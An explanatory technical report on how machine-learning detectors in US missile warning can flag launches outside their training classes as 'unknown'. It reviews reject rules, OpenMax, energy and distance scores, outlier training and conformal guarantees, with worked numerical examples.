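# "Unknown" outputs from missile-warning detectors: how well they flag events outside the training classes, and what crews should do with them

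## Missile warning, trained detectors and the events they were not trained on

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and reporting them to military commanders and political leaders, who may have only minutes to act. The United States does this with infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket exhaust, and with large ground radars. Software sorts the sensor data before a crew on watch decides what to report. Developers are now adding machine learning to that software, training it on labelled examples of past events instead of writing every rule by hand. A trained detector normally assigns every input to one of the kinds of event in its training data, called its known classes. It would therefore normally misclassify a novel event, which is a real event that belongs to none of those classes. Researchers have built detectors that can label an input "unknown" when it appears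 to match no known class, but it is still unclear how far a warning crew can rely on an unknown output.

### From launch to command centre

Suppose a country launches a test rocket with a kind of motor that nobody has flown before. An infrared satellite records a bright point against the Earth. The point moves from one image to the next, and its brightness rises and falls as the motor burns. One satellite can measure only the direction to the rocket. A second satellite measures the direction from another angle, and the point where the two lines of sight cross gives the rocket's position in three dimensions.

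Missile-warning satellites also detect heat from other sources. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, recalls that the Defense Support Program satellites, the American warning constellation that began in 1970, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Jet afterburners show up too. So the first job is to decide whether the bright point is a launch.

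US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, set out its warning procedure in SI 534-16, a 2011 instruction that it released in redacted form in 2018. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of it, though Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, judges that the main design still holds. Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and from known satellites. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction of flight, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres. Strategic Command accepts that it can adjust the rate of anomalous reports in each role but cannot reduce it to zero.

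"Discrimination" here means only separating threatening events from harmless ones, which is narrower than an engineer might expect. A crew does not strictly need to identify a rocket to do this, and can judge an unfamiliar one heading over an empty ocean test range to be no threat. A further step, event typing, assigns the event to a missile type or another reporting category. Typing matters because, in the words of the instruction, it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". The new rocket causes the most difficulty at this step because the correct entry is missing from the list.

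According to Hayes, a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines the satellite data into event reports and sends them to the warning centres. If a rocket is heading for North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, makes the assessment.

By then a radar may also have found the rocket. A warning radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, whether or not its motor is still burning. The American radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain. An Air Force officer explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) that the satellite usually gives the first indication, and minutes later a radar confirms the attack and predicts where it will land. Commanders take no significant action until a source other than satellites has verified the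 sighting, unless the early evidence from one source is substantial. This rule, which warning staff call dual phenomenology, requires agreement between two sensors that rely on different physics. Two infrared satellites do not satisfy it, however well they locate the rocket together, because a heat source that causes an error in one may well cause the same error in the other.

The rule is looser for short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, regional commanders put speed first and accept more false reports, an approach Strategic Command calls "assured" warning.

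For the new rocket, dual phenomenology establishes whether a real object is in flight and roughly where it is going, but it is much less useful for identifying the object. Infrared and radar sensors rely on different physics, but if engineers trained the software for both on the same catalogue of missiles, the new type would be missing from both training sets, and both systems could give it the same wrong label.

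### Why a closed-set classifier always has an answer

A closed-set classifier must give every input one of its known labels. Its output is usually a set of percentages, which look like a measure of how sure the software is but only show how it rates the known labels against each other.

A simplified classifier might have four known classes: missile type A, missile type B, wildfire and jet afterburner. It computes a positive score for each class, then divides each score by the total of all four. If a familiar type A missile scores 90, 6, 3 and 1, the output is 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. If a new rocket fits every class badly and scores 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the output is the same. Dividing by the total forces the percentages to sum to 100 over the known classes and discards the overall level of the scores, which in this example was the only sign that the rocket fit none of them.

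The 90% is therefore the probability that the event is type A, assuming it is one of the four types. The calculation doesn't test that assumption. Real neural networks can do worse than the example, because their scores for an unfamiliar event can be high. Adding a fifth class labelled "other" doesn't solve the problem, because developers have to fill it with examples of things they have already thought of.

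In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is shown a picture of a fox. Because the fox shares visible features with dogs, the classifier labels it "dog", perhaps with a high confidence score. They use the term "closed-space assumption" for the premise that every class met in use was present in training, and they observe that it fails in an open world.

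### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Detection software can be unable to identify an event in at least four situations, and an "unknown" output suits only one of them well.

An ambiguous event fits two or more known classes about equally well. For example, two missile types that share a first stage would be hard to tell apart while that stage burns, and the classifier might assign 48% to one and 47% to the other. The sensible response is to abstain (give no label) or wait a few seconds for more data. An "unknown" output would mislead the crew into looking outside the catalogue when the answer is one of two entries in it.

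The new rocket is a novel event, the case for which researchers designed unknown outputs. The percentages are a poor guide here, because the detector may split them, as it does for an ambiguous event, or may assign 97% to a known missile whose motor burns in a similar way. The more closely the rocket resembles a known missile, the harder it is to catch. Researchers use the term near novelty for a novel event that closely resembles a known class, and far novelty for one that resembles none. A modified version of an existing missile would be near novelty, and this is the kind of surprise a warning crew should most expect, since countries often develop new missiles from old ones.

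Corrupted or test data present the reverse problem, because nothing real has happened but the data can look entirely familiar. In 1979 someone at NORAD mistakenly loaded a test disk into the live warning system, which produced a false attack warning. The following year a faulty 46-cent chip put false attack signals on the screens of other command centres. A simulated attack is designed to resemble a known class, so even a perfect unknown output would not have flagged the 1979 data. In both cases people found the error within about three minutes, in 1980 by checking other sources. Some form of novelty detection might well catch garbled data that resemble no known class. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) mentions a related use of AI, to examine sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment.

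Lastly, the sensor system may discard an event before any classifier receives it. Every infrared system has a threshold below which it cannot separate a signal from the background. The American system calculates a "minimum detectable signal" for each region it watches, which corresponds to the faintest regional missile it can detect there. A new rocket with a cool or short-burning motor could fall below that threshold. Software that deletes unpromising tracks (series of detections joined into one moving object) can also remove a bright rocket that moves in an unexpected way. In either case the classifier has no input to label "unknown", and a crew looking at an empty screen cannot tell whether the system missed a launch or there was none. The only remedies are to change the thresholds and filters or to use another sensor.

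### Three ways of holding back an answer

Engineers use three main methods to make a detector label events more cautiously, and the terms for them are often mixed up. Open-set recognition labels the known classes and rejects events from classes that were absent in training, so an "unknown" output means the detector judged that the event belongs to none of the known classes. In selective prediction, the detector gives a label only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person, without judging whether the event belongs to a new class. This works well for the 48–47 split but misses the new rocket if the classifier gives it the wrong missile label with 97% confidence. An out-of-distribution flag warns that the input looks unlike the training data, whatever label the classifier gives it.

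That last warning can be correct even when no novel event has occurred. Tamang and colleagues separate semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which known classes look different (their example is a dog in a raincoat). Missile warning will soon undergo a good deal of covariate shift. The Space Force sent the last two Defense Support Program satellites into a graveyard orbit in September 2026, and it plans new constellations in low and medium orbits, much closer to the Earth than the old satellites. A missile that crews have watched for decades will look somewhat different through the new sensors. A flag tuned on the old data could go off at every familiar launch until engineers retrain it.

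### Machine learning in missile warning in late 2026

The best-documented use of machine learning in American missile warning is a filter that Northrop Grumman has developed to separate real tracks from false ones in the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the constellation that followed the Defense Support Program. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six to 20 missiles that Hayes cites for a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The 6,500 may be what remains after some earlier screening.

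The filter analyses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real event. At the stated ratio, that would leave 240 false alarms per real event. The Space Force did not say how many of the test tracks were real. If real tracks were as rare in the test as in operations, there were only about 80, and a filter that loses as many as one real event in 30 could keep them all by luck. More importantly, the developers drew on logs of past operations. A test on such logs can show whether the filter keeps the kinds of missile already in them, but not whether it would keep a new kind.

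The filter as described has only two classes, real and false, so it is itself a closed-set classifier and must assign the new rocket to one of them. Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios". Until someone does, the filter classifies the new weapon using the profiles of old ones. Stengel also said that the system would show a doubtful track to the operator for a decision, which would be a real safeguard. But the Space Force's stated aim was to reduce the number of false events that operators see, and an 80% cut is hard to reconcile with showing them every doubtful track. Presumably there is a cut-off between "doubtful" and "false", and its position would determine whether a crew sees the new rocket at all. Neither the company nor the Space Force gives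 the cut-off in these accounts.

It is also unclear whether the filter is in service, as no public confirmation has come to light. The Space Force expected to accept it by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that operational use would begin that year.

The larger change is in the ground system that processes the satellite data. In September 2025, Space Operations Command, which ran the warning units at the time, accepted the second delivery of a new system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, credited it with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, but did not mention machine learning. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and greater sensitivity to faint threats, but did not explain which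 tasks the machine-learning components perform or how often they err. So far FORGE serves the squadron that handles regional warning. Sodders reported in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* a plan to extend it by early 2027 to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission the Space Force describes as "no-fail", and later to match satellite detections with ground radar data in the same system.

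In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts", ideally within two seconds of the data's arrival. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the office's complaint that existing tools struggle to "track emerging threats, and keep threat models current", which is close to an official admission that unfamiliar weapons are a weak point. A confidence score does not fix this by itself, as the four-class example shows. In November the contractor Kratos completed a requirements review for the Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking programme, according to *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026), so at least some of the next generation is still early enough in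 development for a customer to request an unknown output at little cost.

Agahi describes the present systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what comes in, and the head of Strategic Command stressed in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI will not replace humans for key decisions. How a failed match is shown to the operators therefore matters. Agahi reports a proposal to check whether a warning is credible by comparing the infrared signature of the suspected launch with those of known missiles. This check is sound for familiar missiles, but a new rocket would fail it, as would a false alarm. A crew that had learned to read "no match" as "not credible" would dismiss the new rocket's launch, even though that is the launch that most needs a second look.

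Almost nothing is public about event typing. Neither the Space Force nor any contractor discloses in these announcements whether a trained classifier assigns missile types today, which classes it was trained on, or whether it can output "unknown". There also appears to be no public test of unknown outputs on real missile-warning data. The closest measurements come from other infrared and radar datasets, where researchers can withhold a class from training and count how often the detector flags it as unknown.

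## How a detector computes an "unknown" output

Almost every method for producing an "unknown" output calculates a score meant to measure how well an event fits the known classes. If the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, the detector outputs "unknown" instead of a class label. The methods differ mainly in the score they use, and each score works only if novel events differ from known ones in a particular way.

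### Chow's rule

The oldest method weighs the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for giving none. C. K. Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, the classifier abstains when the probability of its top class is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for abstaining, t is 0.1 and the classifier abstains when its top class has a probability below 90%.

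Missile warning needs a version with two kinds of error, because missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm. Let p be the estimated probability that an event is an attack. Let C_miss be the cost of missing an attack, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_r the cost of abstaining. The expected costs are then:

- report an attack: (1 − p) × C_fa
- report no attack: p × C_miss
- abstain: C_r

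Abstaining is cheaper than reporting no attack when p is above C_r/C_miss. It is cheaper than reporting an attack when p is below 1 − C_r/C_fa. The detector should therefore abstain when

C_r/C_miss < p < 1 − C_r/C_fa

Suppose that abstaining carries a loss of 5, a false alarm 100 and a missed attack 1,000. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. To minimize expected loss, the detector abstains when its estimated probability of an attack, p, is between 0.005 and 0.95. At p = 0.5, reporting no attack has an expected loss of 500, reporting an attack 50, and abstaining 5. The lower limit is close to zero because the loss from a missed attack is 200 times the loss from abstaining, so even a 1% chance of an attack justifies asking a person to look.

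Abstaining takes time, so its penalty, C_r, rises as a missile gets closer. If C_r goes from 5 to 50, the band shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.5. Above about 91 the band disappears, and the policy with the lowest expected penalty is always to answer, reporting an attack whenever p exceeds 0.09. Regional commanders, who have less time and accept more false reports, are closer to that situation than the staff who watch for long-range missiles.

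Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, let the penalty for abstaining depend on what the event really was. This suits missile warning, where a delay matters much more if the attack is real. If the penalty for abstaining is 50 for a real attack and 5 otherwise, with the same error penalties as before, their formula keeps the lower limit at about 0.005 but lowers the upper limit from 0.95 to about 0.66, so the detector should report a probable attack sooner.

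Abstaining may not be worthwhile at all. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tried seven sets of costs on a medical dataset for diagnosing diabetes. In four of them, abstaining was never worthwhile because it also gave up the benefit of a correct answer. It was worthwhile when errors had the highest costs, but the classifier then abstained on 70% of the diabetic patients in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones. A warning system with very high error costs could similarly pass most of its difficult cases to the crew.

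Whether the rule leads the detector to abstain also depends on whether it is applied to detecting a launch or identifying the missile type. Suppose a classifier gives 50% to one missile type and 49% to another. The probability that the event is some kind of missile is 99%, so the detector should report a launch. But it should abstain from naming the type, because the top label has only a 50% chance of being right. With a single abstention signal for both questions, the crew would not be able to tell which one the detector could answer.

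### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule is optimal in that no other rule abstains less often for a given error rate. But Dalitz (2009) points out in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that Chow assumed the designer knows every class and all the probabilities. In practice a classifier only estimates the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

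*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the abstention rule for a learned classifier, using the gap between its estimated probabilities and the true ones. The expected loss on an event can come from real overlap between the classes and from errors in the learned probabilities. The best rule is to abstain when the combined loss is too high. A working system can only approximate this rule because the true probabilities are unknown, and the calculation still covers only the known classes.

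If every event belongs to one of the training classes, the only reason to abstain is that the event is ambiguous. Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with naming a separate "distance reject" in 1993, for events too far from all the training examples. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction and notes that more training data may not resolve ambiguity if the measured features don't contain enough information to separate the classes.

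A neural network can easily produce an answer that passes Chow's test for an event that belongs to no known class. The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose that a new rocket produces logits of 8, 1 and 0:

- e⁸ ≈ 2,981
- e¹ ≈ 2.7
- e⁰ = 1

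The top probability is 2,981/2,984.7, or about 0.999. If the top class is a missile, p is above 0.95 and the detector reports an attack. If the top class is a wildfire and the other two are missiles, p is about 0.001, below the lower limit of 0.005, and the detector dismisses the launch. It abstains in neither case, and the mistake it makes depends on which known class the rocket resembles.

Boult et al. write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown". Calibrating the probabilities better, so that labels given 90% are right nine times in ten, doesn't solve the problem either. According to *MetaMax* (2022), the usual calibration methods also assume that every class is known, and they perform poorly when that is false.

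The same assumption undermines a way of monitoring a detector without confirmed labels, which are scarce in missile warning. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rate of abstention at different cut-offs. If engineers lower the cut-off from 90% to 89%, each newly accepted label has about a one in ten chance of being wrong. Adding up the expected errors from all such steps gives the total error rate. But a novel event with a top probability of 0.999 adds only 0.001 to the expected number of errors, even though its label is certainly wrong, so the calculated error rate could be very low even if the detector mislabelled every new type of missile.

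### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of neural networks, confidence rises when an event looks nothing like the training data. These networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged.

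Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all the values of almost any input by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit. For example, if the top logit rises by 3 per step, the only other logit rises by 2, and they start equal, the top class's probability is about 0.993 after five steps and 0.99995 after ten.

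A cut-off on the softmax probability cannot catch such inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, cannot catch them either, because the gap between the logits grows without limit and will exceed any constant. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits approach zero far from the stored training examples. With four known classes, each probability then approaches 25%. False confidence far from the training examples is therefore a property of particular architectures, and a designer can in principle avoid it.

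The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum value, as do the readings of an infrared sensor that saturates. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, although they still used the idea behind it to construct images that received high confidence.

More importantly for missile warning, the theorem is about inputs far from the training data, but a modified missile can get a high score because it shares features with the old one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the overconfidence in open-set recognition to this overlap. The network has learned which features separate the known classes from one another, and a new class may share those features.

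### Open-space risk and openness

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) expressed the problem as a quantity that a training procedure could minimise, called open-space risk. Feature space has one dimension for each quantity the detector uses, such as burn time or brightness. Open space is the part of feature space far from any training example. Open-space risk is the share of the region labelled as a known class that lies in open space.

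For example, suppose all recorded type A missiles burned for 110 to 190 seconds. A classifier labels everything above 100 seconds as type A, and the sensor can record burns of up to 1,000 seconds. The labelled region is 900 seconds wide, but only 80 of those seconds are close to real examples, so the open-space risk is 820/900, or 91%. If the engineers restrict the label to burns between 100 and 200 seconds, the risk falls to 20%.

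Shrinking the region further would reduce open-space risk but exclude some type A missiles. Open-set training therefore minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. The designer chooses the weight, as with the penalties in Chow's rule. A closed-set classifier assigns a known class to every point in feature space, so there is no limit on how much open space it labels.

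Openness is a simpler number that describes a test. Scheirer and colleagues defined it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

where the target classes are those the detector has to recognise. Consider a detector trained on four classes, all of which it must recognise. If the test contains only those four, openness is 0. Adding six novel classes makes ten test classes, and openness rises to 1 − √(8/14), or about 0.24. The formula counts classes without asking how similar they are. Six modified missiles and six kinds of volcano would give the same openness, though the missiles would be much harder to reject. And outside a test, nobody knows how many new classes there will be.

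### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult applied these ideas to deep networks with OpenMax, which they introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). OpenMax replaces the softmax step in a network that engineers have already trained, and it adds an explicit "unknown" class. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline:

1. Run the trained network on its training events and record the logits of every event that it classifies correctly.
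2. Average these logits within each known class to obtain a class mean.
3. Measure the distance of each training event from its class mean, keep only the largest distances and fit a Weibull distribution to them.
4. For a new event, measure the distance to the means of its highest-scoring classes and look up how extreme each distance would be for a genuine member.
5. Reduce the logits of those classes accordingly, move what was removed into a new "unknown" logit and apply the softmax to the enlarged list.

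The Weibull distribution is a standard statistical model for extreme values. OpenMax fits it only to the largest distances because the many ordinary events near the mean give little information about how far a genuine member can stray. For a distance d above a starting value τ, the fitted curve is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the scale and κ the shape. F is near 0 for an unremarkable distance and near 1 for an extreme one.

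In the new rocket example, the logits were 8, 1 and 0. If the fit for the top class gave τ = 2, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2, and the rocket is 4.3 units from the class mean, F is about 0.9. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, it removes 90% of that logit, leaving 0.8, and moves the other 7.2 to "unknown". After the softmax, the probability of "unknown" is about 99.6%. If the rocket had been closer to the mean, with F = 0.3, the logits would have been 5.6 for the known class and 2.4 for "unknown", and the probability of "unknown" would have been only about 4%. The output changes from one answer to the other over a fairly narrow range of distances, so it depends heavily on the fit of the tail.

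The designer must choose how many of the largest distances to use. In experiments on ILSVRC 2012, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Bendale and Boult found that using more distances made OpenMax better at rejecting unfamiliar and deliberately misleading images. Above 20, overall performance began to fall because OpenMax rejected too many familiar images. A missile type that the sensor has recorded only a dozen times provides fewer than 20 distances to fit.

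In the version that Kareinen and colleagues describe, OpenMax labels an event "unknown" if the "unknown" class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a set threshold. An event whose probability is split almost evenly between two known missiles could therefore be labelled "unknown", although it is only ambiguous. The calculation applies the two tests separately, so a display could easily show which one led to the label.

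The conference version of the paper, *Towards Open Set* (2016), includes a proof that OpenMax bounds open-space risk. This is an improvement on the softmax, but a bounded risk can still be large. OpenMax also measures distances between logits, and two physically different events can have nearly the same logits. In a later survey, Boult, a co-inventor of OpenMax, and his colleagues judged that the techniques then available, despite their provable bounds, were "genuinely insufficient for handling unknown inputs", especially in deep networks.

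### Energy scores

A simpler approach is to keep the information that the softmax discards. The energy score, which Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, use in their detector, is

E = −log(sum of e^logit over the known classes)

Lower energy should mean a more familiar event. In the earlier four-class example, the scores (e^logit) summed to 100 for the known missile and 1 for the new rocket. Their energies are therefore −4.6 and 0, although their percentages were identical.

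Engineers can compute the energy score from an existing classifier without retraining. It works if a novel event produces weak logits for every known class. The new rocket, with logits of 8, 1 and 0, does not, and its energy of about −8 would normally make it look familiar. The result from Hein and colleagues points to a further problem. Where the top logit keeps rising with distance from the training data, the energy keeps falling, so events look more familiar the farther they are from that data.

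### Distance scores

A distance score compares the features of an event directly with those of training examples. Dubuisson and Masson used the average distance to the nearest few examples. Newer methods train a network to place events of the same class close together, then measure a new event's distance to a class centre or to stored examples. Kareinen and colleagues tested two such methods on plankton, whose species often differ only subtly, much as related missiles do.

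Distance, like energy, adds information that the probabilities leave out. Dalitz gives the example of a basic nearest-neighbour classifier, which estimates the probability that an event is type A as the share of the nearest examples that are type A. If the five nearest examples are all type A, the estimate is 100%, whether they are very close to the event or extremely far from it.

The designer also needs a cut-off, preferably one that can be set without examples of novel events. Kareinen and colleagues set one for each class from the scores of known events. For instance, if 99% of known type A events meet the cut-off, the false-unknown rate (the share of known events wrongly reported as unknown) is about 1% for that class. Separate cut-offs made the tested methods more accurate on average, although a single well-chosen cut-off also worked well. Neither approach determines the share of novel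 events the detector will miss, because that also depends on their scores.

### One event, two scores

Energy and distance can produce opposite results for the same event. Suppose a detector is trained on two missile types and measures three features of each launch. All the values in this example are invented.

| Feature | Type A average | Type B average | Usual scatter within a type | The new event |
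|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn time | 60 s | 120 s | 10 s | 118 s |
| Peak brightness (arbitrary units) | 40 | 80 | 10 | 82 |
| Acceleration at burnout | 30 m/s² | 30 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 54 m/s² |

The classifier has learned to use burn time and brightness. It ignores acceleration, which is the same for both types and doesn't help to tell them apart. Its logit for type B is

(burn time − 90)/10 + (brightness − 60)/10

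and its logit for type A is the same number with the sign reversed. For the new event this gives 2.8 + 2.2 = 5.0 for type B and −5.0 for type A. The softmax probability of type B is above 99.99%. The energy is −5.0, exactly the value for an average type B launch.

The distance score uses all three features, each divided by its usual scatter. In these units, the event differs from the type B average by 0.2 in burn time, 0.2 in brightness and 6 in acceleration, so its distance is about 6.0.

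If the features vary independently and follow bell curves, an energy cut-off of about −1.7 and a distance cut-off of about 3.4 would each flag roughly 1% of known launches as "unknown". The new event has an energy score of −5.0, which is well inside the familiar range, so a detector using that score labels it type B. A detector using the distance score outputs "unknown" because 6.0 is far above the cut-off.

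The energy score can also flag a launch that the distance score accepts. For example, a type B launch with a weak motor might burn for 102 seconds and reach a brightness of 62, with normal acceleration. Its logits are 1.4 and −1.4, which give an energy of about −1.5, high enough for the energy score to flag it as unknown. The distance score accepts it because it is only about 2.5 from the type B average. The energy is high mainly because the launch lies near the boundary with type A, so the energy score is partly measuring ambiguity between the two types.

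The distance score flags the new event in this example only because acceleration is one of its inputs. Deep networks usually compute distance from learned features, and training for classification encourages them to drop information that doesn't separate the known classes. If the only learned feature were the type B logit, the new event would be at a distance of zero from the type B average, and both scores would accept it. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) discusses a related failure called the "familiarity trap", in which a network that relies on attributes shared by several classes places a similar new class close to the old ones, often with high confidence. It therefore seems sensible for a missile-warning detector to calculate at least one distance from basic physical measurements, including those the classifier doesn't need.

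### Reconstruction error

Another family of detectors works by rebuilding the input. Engineers train a network to compress data from known events into a few numbers and then reproduce the original data from those numbers. The score is the difference between the original and the copy, for instance the average squared difference in brightness over a burn. Because the network was trained only on known events, it should copy a novel one badly.

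That expectation is reasonable for an event with a strange shape, such as a burn that stops and restarts when no known missile does this. It is much less safe for a new event that resembles a known one, because a network that can copy the smooth rise and fall of one motor can probably copy that of a slightly different motor. Bahavan and colleagues note that reconstruction methods can fail in this case and that they take a lot of computation. A large error doesn't prove that an event is new either, since a damaged sensor can also produce data that the network can't copy.

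Reconstruction can run beside a classifier without altering it, so designers can add it to an old system. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. It normally detects only novelty, because it does not use the classifier's uncertainty about which known label is right. An energy score is a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output and so cannot detect differences that the classifier ignores. An integrated rejector is a single model trained both to classify and to reject. It may work better, but engineers have to train a new model.

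### Training with example outliers

Engineers can also train the network to give low confidence on examples that belong to no known class. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise, some made by shuffling the pixels of real images and some from random values. They trained the network to classify the real images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the noise. The network still gave high confidence on some images very close to the noise, so they also searched for the nearby variation that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. Confidence fell on both noise and unrelated real images, and accuracy on the original task changed little.

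Others have used large collections of real images as outliers, or have generated artificial ones. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), for example, extends OpenMax with synthetic unknowns. All these methods depend on whether what the network learns from the training outliers also applies to the novel events it meets in use. Random noise is extremely unlike the training classes (far novelty), so a network could learn to reject it without getting better at rejecting a modified missile. Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize generated outliers because they may not resemble real unknown data.

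In missile warning, developers could get outliers by simulating motors nobody has built or by leaving known missiles out of the class list. Either would probably be more useful than noise, but they would still be the developers' guesses, like the contents of an "other" class. As Dalitz observes, the distribution of the unknown class is unknown, so no training set can supply it.

### What recent work has changed

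Researchers have taken simple scores more seriously since OpenMax. Vaze and colleagues found that the largest logit, with no further processing, can match or beat more elaborate open-set methods, and both Kareinen and colleagues and Bahavan and colleagues draw on this finding. Vaze and colleagues also found that networks that classify known classes more accurately tend to be better at rejecting new ones, so a good part of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may have come from better classifiers.

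Researchers have responded by working on the features themselves. Bahavan and colleagues train a network so that each known class occupies its own direction in feature space, at right angles to the others. They also blend pairs of training images and their labels to imitate events that fit no class well. The method improved results by up to about 5% on a benchmark that tests fine distinctions between similar classes. The gain is modest but useful, because new events that closely resemble known ones matter most for missile warning.

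Another approach uses unlabelled data. Lyu and Beksi start with a mixture of known and unknown objects, treat the unlabelled examples with the highest energy as probable unknowns, and train the network to raise their energy further. They repeat this as people label more examples. In their experiments on images and three-dimensional objects, the method used labelling effort more efficiently than earlier methods.

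A warning organisation has plenty of the unlabelled data this method needs, but would face two problems in using it. There are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, so the highest-energy examples would probably be mostly unusual clutter. And a new missile that gets low energy from the start would never enter the set of probable unknowns, so the training would not correct the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues instead add small random changes to a trained network's parameters and compare the average of the altered outputs with the original output. On their data, the average moved further from the original for known events than for unknown ones, so their detector flags an event as unknown when the two stay almost the same. They acknowledge that this can fail when an unknown event closely resembles a known class, so they add a second stage that trains more classifiers on the events already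 flagged and uses them to re-examine the rest.

Zhao and colleagues report better results than OpenMax and several newer methods on most measures. However, the second stage of their method needs a pool of incoming events to learn from, and a warning crew may have only a single launch and a few seconds. The researchers also put a fifth of the examples from the "unknown" classes into the validation data, which they used to choose the cut-off and other settings. The developers of a missile-warning detector have no examples of the next new missile. They could tune the settings on known missiles withheld from training, but they would have to guess how closely those resemble the new one.

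## What theory guarantees about unfamiliar events, and how performance is measured

Recordings of known events are enough to limit a detector's false-unknown rate but not its missed-novelty rate, which is the share of novel events that get a known label. The missed-novelty rate depends on events nobody has recorded. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) states that, without assumptions about such events, a network's outputs on them can be "arbitrarily bad". Theorists have therefore tried to work out which assumptions would be enough to limit the missed-novelty rate.

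### A guaranteed limit on false unknowns

Conformal inference is a statistical method that can put a limit on the false-unknown rate of almost any detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure. Engineers train the detector on some of their known events and set aside n others, the calibration events, which they score afterwards. When a new event arrives, they compute its conformal p-value:

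p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few known events look as strange as the new one. If four of 999 calibration events have scores at least as extreme as the new event's, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. If the engineers have set the level at 1%, the detector outputs "unknown".

The detector is guaranteed to flag a known event at most 1% of the time. If the new event is really a known one, and its score is ranked with the other 999 from most to least extreme, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, because it differs from the others only in arriving last. Its p-value is 1% or less only if it lands in the top ten, and the probability of that is 10/1,000. Ties can only raise the p-value and make a flag less likely. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor at distinguishing unfamiliar events from known ones.

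The guarantee requires the new event and the calibration events to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent events from a single unchanging source meet this condition. Missile-warning events often wouldn't, since wildfires are seasonal, launches in one exercise resemble each other, and a new satellite changes how everything looks. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions that allow for covariate shift, but they require an estimate of how the new data differ from the old, which engineers may not have when a new satellite starts operating.

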